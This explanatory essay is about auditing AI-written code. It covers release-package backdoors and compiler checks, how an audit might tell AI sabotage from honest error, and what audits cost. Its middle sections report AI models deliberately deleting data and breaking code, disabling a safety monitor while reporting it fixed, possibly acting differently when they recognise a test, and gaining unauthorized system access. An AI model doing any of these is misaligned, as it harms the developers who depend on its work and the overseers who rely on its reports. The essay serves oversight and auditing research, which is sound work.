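### When the source is clean but the program isn't

An auditor who reads every line of the source code may still miss a backdoor in the program that customers use, because the release package can contain code that the public codebase does not. According to Freund, part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the release package but not in the public codebase. The attacks on ProFTPD and vsFTPd also relied on altered release packages, which the attackers put on the projects' own download servers.

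A signed build record can help, but the auditor has to trust the service that signed it. A reproducible build lets her check the result herself. She builds the program on her own machine from the same source code, with the same tools and settings, and compares her copy with the official one. If every bit matches, nobody altered the official program during or after the build, unless her own build was altered in the same way. She can be more confident if several people get the same result on independent machines.

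Most programs don't pass this comparison without some preparation. A build tool may insert the current date, for example, or process files in a different order each time. Developers have to remove such differences first, or they can't tell whether a mismatch comes from tampering or from the build process itself.

This preparation is becoming more common. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian had begun to block new packages from its next release if nobody could reproduce them. Debian also blocks existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Paul Gevers, a member of the team, wrote in a follow-up that there would be exceptions and that he hoped their number would fall, so an auditor still has to check whether a package is one of them.

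A match shows only that the program came from a particular set of source files, which may not be the ones the auditor read. If two people had built XZ Utils from the same altered release package, their copies could have matched even though both contained the backdoor. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports that after the discovery, Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building XZ Utils directly from the public codebase.

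The tools that build a program may also be compromised. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned that a compiler could add a backdoor to the programs it translates, even if the compiler's source code looked clean. An ordinary reproducible build might not reveal this, because everyone who used the same compiler would get the same altered program.

David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling addresses this problem with a second compiler, preferably one from unrelated developers. Suppose that an auditor has the source code of compiler A and a working copy of A that supposedly compiled itself from that source. She also has a different compiler, B. The check has three steps:

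1. She uses B to compile A's source code. The result should do the same job as A, but its instructions will probably differ, because B translates code in its own way.
2. She uses this new version of A to compile A's source code again.
3. She compares the result of the second step with her original copy of A, bit by bit.

The two copies should be identical if the builds are reproducible. Both are translations of the same source code, and the compilers that produced them should follow the same rules because they also came from A's source. If the copies differ, the original may contain something its source does not, although the build could also have introduced a harmless difference. If they match, the original corresponds to its source, unless B contains the same hidden change.

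It makes more sense for the maintainers of a compiler or operating system to run this check than for most companies to do it themselves, since thousands of companies may use the same software. The check also leaves open whether the source code itself contains a backdoor, so someone still has to read the source of compiler A, which for a major compiler means millions of lines.

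## Could an audit tell sabotage by an AI from an honest mistake?

Nobody adds a secret account with a fixed password by accident, but it is much harder to tell how most faults got into the code. The agent that removed the time limit from the online shop's text-message links may have been careless or may have wanted to make the shop easy to break into.

Whether an AI model can intend anything is disputed, but an auditor can work with a practical version of the question. An agent that made an honest mistake misunderstood something, lacked an instruction or took a shortcut. A saboteur chooses a fault because it does harm, and will probably do it again given the chance. Some cases fall in between. If somebody planted bad examples in a model's training code, as in the attacks that Gao and colleagues traced, a person intended the harm and the model only repeated what it had learned.

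### When the reason matters

The repair is usually the same whether the agent sabotaged the code or made an honest mistake. If the agent removed a time limit, for example, the developers have to put it back and add a test for it.

Whether a fault was sabotage or an honest mistake affects what the auditor does next. If it was a mistake, she can look for others like it, such as other links that never expire. She has no reason to expect the next fault to resemble this one if the model was sabotaging the code, so she would have to recheck everything it wrote, including its tests, its reviews of other agents' code and the summaries it left in the records.

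After suspecting sabotage, the Linux kernel developers rechecked the University of Minnesota's commits and found that most were correct. That review was small, but at a company where one model wrote most of the code, the same response could mean rechecking most of the codebase. An auditor who mistakes an accident for sabotage could therefore waste a lot of work, while one who dismisses real sabotage as an accident may leave other planted faults in place.

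AI developers have more at stake than a shop does. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, produce training data, monitor other agents and assess new models. If Claude sabotaged that work, the next model could be less safe, and the tests meant to reveal this might be faulty too.

### Judging intent from the code

A fault is evidence of sabotage only if a saboteur would be more likely than an honest agent to produce it. Suppose an honest agent would drop the time limit in one of every 100 similar tasks, and a saboteur would drop it in one of every five. The fault is then 20 times as likely to appear in a saboteur's work. But saboteurs are presumably rare, so most such faults would still be honest mistakes, just as most alarms about backdoors would be false.

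An action is much stronger evidence of sabotage if an honest agent would almost never do the same thing. If an agent deleted the shop's order records and wrote in its log that it wanted to damage the business, that one case would be enough to show sabotage.

Researchers can measure how well auditors tell sabotaged code from honest code by asking them to score how suspicious each codebase seems. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1. In an April 2026 test on nine machine-learning codebases, the best AI auditor scored 0.77 and located the planted fault about half the time, and people helped by AI did no better. At 0.77, an auditor given one sabotaged and one honest codebase would find the honest one more suspicious almost a quarter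 of the time. That is useful for deciding what to examine first, but far too unreliable for accusing a model of sabotage.

A session log, if one survives, can change how an auditor judges an agent's actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. An auditor who saw only the break-ins would probably judge them more harshly than one who had also read the instructions. But the right log can be difficult to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and the company later searched about 481 million.

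### Testing the model instead

An auditor who can't tell from the code whether a flaw was sabotage or an honest mistake could test the model that wrote it, by giving it many realistic tasks and watching for sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch a model that was trying to harm the company.

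The researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. The training examples came from a model that had been told to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers removed those instructions and the model's private reasoning before training, so the saboteurs learned mainly from its actions. The three saboteurs learned to delete data, break code and give unhelpful answers, mostly in work for Anthropic. Two benign models served as a comparison.

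An automated auditing agent then put all five models through invented situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

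The auditing agent would have done much worse alone. Its overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but these transcripts were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehavior. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An auditor who uses AI agents on a large codebase could miss sabotage in the same way if she reads only their final summary.

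Sabotage can closely resemble a bad repair. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur switched off the monitor's ability to detect misbehavior and reported that the service was fixed. Agents in Deng and colleagues' study also weakened protections to get rid of errors, though presumably nobody had trained them to sabotage anything.

The reverse happened in another transcript, where a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, but then correctly refused an employee's unauthorized request. It would have seemed trustworthy if judged by that action alone.

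When Treutlein and colleagues had a model look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the benign models' work too. One benign model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report. But unlike the benign models, the saboteurs sometimes did things too destructive to be explained by a mistake, or stated an intention to do harm.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage from an audit, so they call them "overt". The result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that sometimes sabotages its work openly. It is much weaker evidence that the audit can catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, or whose sabotage always looks like an ordinary mistake.

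Three saboteurs are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The saboteurs were somewhat easier to catch because they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish from them. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out from their scores alone.

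Treutlein and colleagues suggest that to detect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, auditors might have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks instead of reading single transcripts. They had not seen their auditing agents do this well.

Such a comparison could take a lot of work. Suppose one model leaves a serious fault in 2% of its tasks and another in 4%. An auditor would need about 1,100 tasks from each model, by the usual formula for comparing two rates, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the standard 5% significance level. She would also need a reliable way to recognize the faults. Even if she found a difference, the second model might be worse at programming rather than sabotaging its work.

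An auditor at another company could run similar tests on the model that wrote that company's code, if she knew which model it was and the developer still offered that version. The results would show how the model tends to behave, but not why it removed a particular time limit two years earlier.

### Anthropic's case and METR's doubts

Most companies will have to rely partly on what a model's developer has found out about it. Anthropic has published several assessments of misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the report.

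Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't get around the company's checks without leaving signs. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no serious misbehavior is much weaker evidence that there is none if a model can misbehave secretly.

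Anthropic also argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do catastrophic harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model's behavior in general is severely misaligned without anyone having noticed. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. If a model did try to cause harm inside the company, Anthropic thinks monitoring, restrictions on what agents can access, and pull request reviews would probably limit the damage.

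The company lists weaknesses in this case, too. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is a reasonable way to find errors but only weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring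 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is easy to misread on its own, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe may still be able to leave a harmful fault in a password-reset page. METR's main reason for reassurance may also weaken as models improve, and Anthropic is finding those improvements harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities.

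METR had raised related doubts earlier in the year about a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but worried that the model might behave differently when it recognized a test. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR was confident partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Auditors of old software have similar evidence from years of use, but a few weeks is a short time, and subtle sabotage might not cause an incident that anyone would notice.

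METR's October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all its conclusions.

METR had much more access when it reviewed a different section in November, on AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This access doesn't necessarily help others check the result. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about passages missing from METR's related report on AI research at Anthropic, the company declined to provide them because they were commercially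 sensitive. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks lack of access is only part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

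Until they do, an auditor who cites a favorable assessment of a model should say who made it, what the assessors could see and which risk they were judging. She shouldn't treat a low risk of catastrophe as a reason to skip the code the model wrote.

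## What does a full audit cost?

Someone has to pay to examine the code a model wrote, however well the model did in its developer's tests. The cost has four parts: searching for faults, confirming that each reported fault is real, repairing it, and checking the repair. AI has made searching much cheaper. Confirming faults that crash a program has also become cheaper, because a tool can verify the crash. Repairing faults and checking the repairs still take a lot of human time, and published audit prices often omit some of it.

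### Reading a million lines

One of the largest measurements of how fast people review code dates from 2006, when SmartBear studied developers at Cisco who used the code review tool it sells. According to SmartBear's account in CM Crossroads, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing program for ten months, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines.

SmartBear advised reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that anyone reading faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

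The evidence behind this advice is weaker than the size of the study suggests. At 400 lines each, 2,500 reviews would have covered only a million lines, so more than two thirds of the code must have been in reviews above the recommended limit. Conley points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the study had no control group and that reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the same code. In a sample of 300 reviews, 61% found no defects. But slower reviewers did tend to find more. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

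Suppose one person reads a million lines at 200 to 400 lines an hour, a careful pace by this standard:

1,000,000 / 400 = 2,500 hours, and 1,000,000 / 200 = 5,000 hours

One reader working full time, 1,800 hours a year, would need about 1.4 to 2.8 years for a single pass, or about twice as long if she can concentrate for only four hours a day. Ten readers would finish sooner, but each would see only a tenth of the code and might miss faults that involve two distant parts of the program.

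These rates may not hold for a whole system. Cisco's developers read changes to a program they worked on, and they could ask the author about anything they didn't understand. An auditor of unread code first has to learn how the program fits together and what it is supposed to do. But large codebases also contain repetitive code that she can skim. For a careful security audit, 2,500 to 5,000 hours is probably too low.

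An agent's explanations could help an auditor read the code faster, but they might also cause the auditor to miss defects. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had added notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found very few defects in that code. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley thought it more likely that the notes had made reviewers less critical. If he is right, an agent's explanations could have the same effect on an auditor.

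### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,000 runs of an AI search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. In this method, Claude ranks a program's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs, and separate agents then search different files, starting with the most promising. The OpenBSD runs turned up a serious bug that had been there for 27 years and several dozen other findings.

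The run that found the old bug cost less than $50, but the researchers had to pay for every run because nobody knew in advance which would succeed. At an average of about $20 a run, an auditor with $50 could pay for only two or three and couldn't count on finding such a bug.

If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the bug, two or three runs have about a one in 400 chance. Even another 1,000 runs would have only about a 63% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The true chance per run is unknown because a single success isn't enough to estimate it.

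The cost per finding is more useful. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost at most $500 on average. A search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and also found several important vulnerabilities. These figures cover only the runs, not the work of the contractors who confirmed the reports or the developers who had to repair the faults. Finding nearly all the faults in a codebase may also cost far more than finding some of them.

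In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, seven teams entered AI systems that searched for vulnerabilities and repaired them. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code and found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities, or 77%. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 per million lines. Less than a quarter of the money went to language models.

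This is far less than it would cost to pay a person to read the code, but a system can "analyze" a line without examining it as a careful reader would. The total also leaves out the cost of building the systems.

### What funders pay for professional audits

Companies rarely publish what they pay for audits, but charities and public bodies that fund audits of open-source software often do. Many of them work through the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that hires security firms and manages the work.

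OSTIF's *2024 Sovereign Tech Agency Security Audit Impact Report* (2025) covers seven projects, with $472,000 in funding and 1,865 hours of expert work. That comes to about $67,000 and 266 hours per project, or $253 an hour. OSTIF reports that audits in an earlier program, paid for by Amazon Web Services, cost a similar $74,000 on average.

At $253 an hour, one careful reading of a million lines would cost about $630,000 to $1.27 million. A company that hired the same firms directly might pay more, since OSTIF usually gets a 30 to 40% discount on labor, according to its report *2024* (2025).

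Auditors can't carefully read a large codebase in 266 hours. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, they could read about 53,000 to 106,000 lines if they did nothing else, and they usually spend much of the time building tests. Funders therefore choose a narrow scope. OSTIF (2026) lists an audit of curl that covered only the parts for HTTP/3, a newer way of transferring web pages. Another audit dealt with the fuzz tests for LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, and raised the amount of code they reached from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines. That is useful, but it is not the same as a person reading the code.

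Even 100 days of work may cover only part of a program. Quarkslab, a security firm, spent that long on Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin. Because the codebase is so large, the auditors concentrated on the code that communicates with other computers and closely connected parts. They spent about a third of the time reading code and the rest testing it. They reported two low-severity findings and 13 recommendations, but readers can conclude little from this about the parts they left out.

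OSTIF puts the average cost in the seven-project program at $3,000 per repaired fault or new tool. The average is about $9,400 if only the 50 repaired faults are counted. The 2024 and 2025 audits funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency cost about $9,700 per finding ($642,000 for 66 findings), and 39 of those findings were minor. Auditors find faults quickly in bad code, so an audit of a carelessly written program could have a low cost per finding and still leave the company with a huge repair bill.

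A much deeper audit is possible when the code is small and a fault could be very expensive. Aave Labs develops software for lending cryptocurrency, where a single mistake could let somebody steal customers' money. It budgeted up to $1.5 million for the security of version 4. Over about a year, several firms and independent researchers spent a total of roughly 345 days reviewing the same code, and they also used fuzzing and formal verification.

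### Prices for AI code review

AI review services mostly check changes as they arrive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review. The price depends on the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected problems to verify, according to Anthropic's help pages. A company pays more if it has the service review a pull request again after each update.

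At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened about 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. Reviewing each one once would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer per month. The total would be substantial for a large company, but the amount per developer is less than the cost of five hours of an auditor's time at OSTIF's rate.

If the online shop had paid for such reviews while agents wrote a million lines in changes of 200 lines each, it would have spent $75,000 to $125,000 on 5,000 reviews. An auditor can't use this as the price of reviewing the finished codebase. She might need fewer reviews, since later changes will have replaced some of the earlier code, but she would also have to look for faults that involve several changes.

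Claude Security, another Anthropic product, reviews all the code in a project. Anthropic charges by the amount of text the model processes, and the product keeps reviewing the code after the first pass, so the cost continues for as long as a customer uses it.

Any price may soon be out of date. Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026) found that three of five AI review services changed how they charge between April and June. Codacy sells code-checking tools, but its warning is reasonable. Its *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request* (2026) adds that charging by use makes bills harder to predict than a fixed price per developer.

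### Comparing the prices

The table sets these examples side by side. The first row uses OSTIF's hourly cost.

| Work | Code covered | Price or effort | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reading | 1 million lines | $630,000 to $1.27 million | One careful pass |
| Seven open-source audits, 2024 | Mostly selected parts | $472,000 | About 266 hours per project, including new tests |
| Bitcoin Core audit | Network code and related parts | 100 person-days | One third reading, two thirds testing |
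| Aave version 4 | One small codebase | Up to $1.5 million | Several teams examining the same code |
| AI search of OpenBSD | Files chosen by likely risk | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs |
| DARPA final, 2025 | 54 million lines | $359,000 | Found 77% of known vulnerabilities |

A price per line would be misleading for most of these. Aave's budget paid for people to examine the same lines repeatedly and check the fixes, while the OpenBSD figure covers only the search. A low price per line may also mean that the review was superficial.

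The AI searches are cheaper than having people read the same amount of code. The savings on a complete audit would depend on what happens to the reports.

### Confirming, repairing and checking

AI can produce bug reports faster than people can deal with them. After a month with Mythos Preview, several organizations told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But in October, people still had to review about 23,000 possible bugs from Anthropic's own searches of open-source software. At an hour each, this would take one person working full time almost 13 years, though some may be quick to dismiss and others could take days.

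Aave Labs ran three AI tools on versions 3 and 4 of its software and had people check every report. It judged 20 of the 71 findings valid, all of them minor and some already known. Every finding that a tool had rated high or critical was a false alarm. This code had already gone through many audits, so few real faults were left. The tools did better on less heavily audited code, which suggests that checking reports could waste less effort on code that nobody has read.

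Faults that cause a crash are the cheapest to confirm. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg, because a tool checked each memory error automatically. People still had to judge how serious the faults were. Contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed, but reviewers agreed less often in the larger set of findings that CyberScoop reported on. A company that skips this review may spend its repair budget on the wrong faults.

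AI can also write repairs quickly. The systems in DARPA's final took an average of 45 minutes per patch and repaired 43 of the 70 known vulnerabilities. In real projects, maintainers still have to decide whether a patch is acceptable. Even with AI's help, Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write code for its Firefox repairs. According to OSTIF, commercial audit budgets rarely include the time a project's own developers spend on the audit, so the real cost may be well above the auditor's quote.

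Checking repairs can be a large job in itself. Aave Labs' first round of audits took 275 days, and a second round, mainly to check the repairs, added 80. GAO expected testing to take more than half the money spent on Year 2000 repairs.

Suppose an AI search of the shop's code costs $20,000 and produces 400 reports, of which 120 turn out to be real. Every assumption in this example is invented except the cost of $253 an hour.

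| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | AI runs only | $20,000 |
| Confirming 400 reports | 1 hour each | $101,000 |
| Repairing 120 faults | 4 hours each | $121,000 |
| Checking 120 repairs | 2 hours each | $61,000 |
| Total | 1,120 hours of people's time | $303,000 |

Searching makes up only about 7% of the total cost, so making it free would save little. It could even raise the total if the company used the savings to run more searches and got more reports to confirm. Halving the time to confirm a report would save about $50,000. Agents could also reduce the other costs, but the company would then need another way to know that their judgments and repairs were right.

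### Would it be cheaper to rewrite the code?

Agents have made it much cheaper to rewrite a program, so a company might prefer to replace its code instead of auditing it. The new code needs an audit too, so rewriting saves money only if it reduces the cost of auditing and repair by more than the rewrite itself costs.

Aave's redesign for version 4 supports part of this argument. According to Aave Labs' budget request, *[ARFC] Aave V4 Security Funding*, market prices for audits had risen since version 3, but auditors quoted less than expected because the new code was smaller and more modular. Aave Labs still asked for up to $1.5 million to audit it. The request shows that smaller code can be cheaper to audit, but not that rewriting is cheaper overall, because it doesn't compare that sum with the cost of keeping and auditing the old version.

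Cutting a million lines to 600,000 would save the shop 1,000 to 2,000 hours of reading, worth about $250,000 to $510,000 at OSTIF's rate. The savings would be much smaller if an AI system did most of the searching. The shop would have to weigh these savings against the cost of writing the new program, moving its data and finding any features the agents had left out.

Missing features could easily use up the savings. Filling the gaps in the rebuilt `make` took about a week, even with a detailed manual and plenty of real software to test it on. The shop may have neither for its own code, so customers might be the first to notice what is missing.
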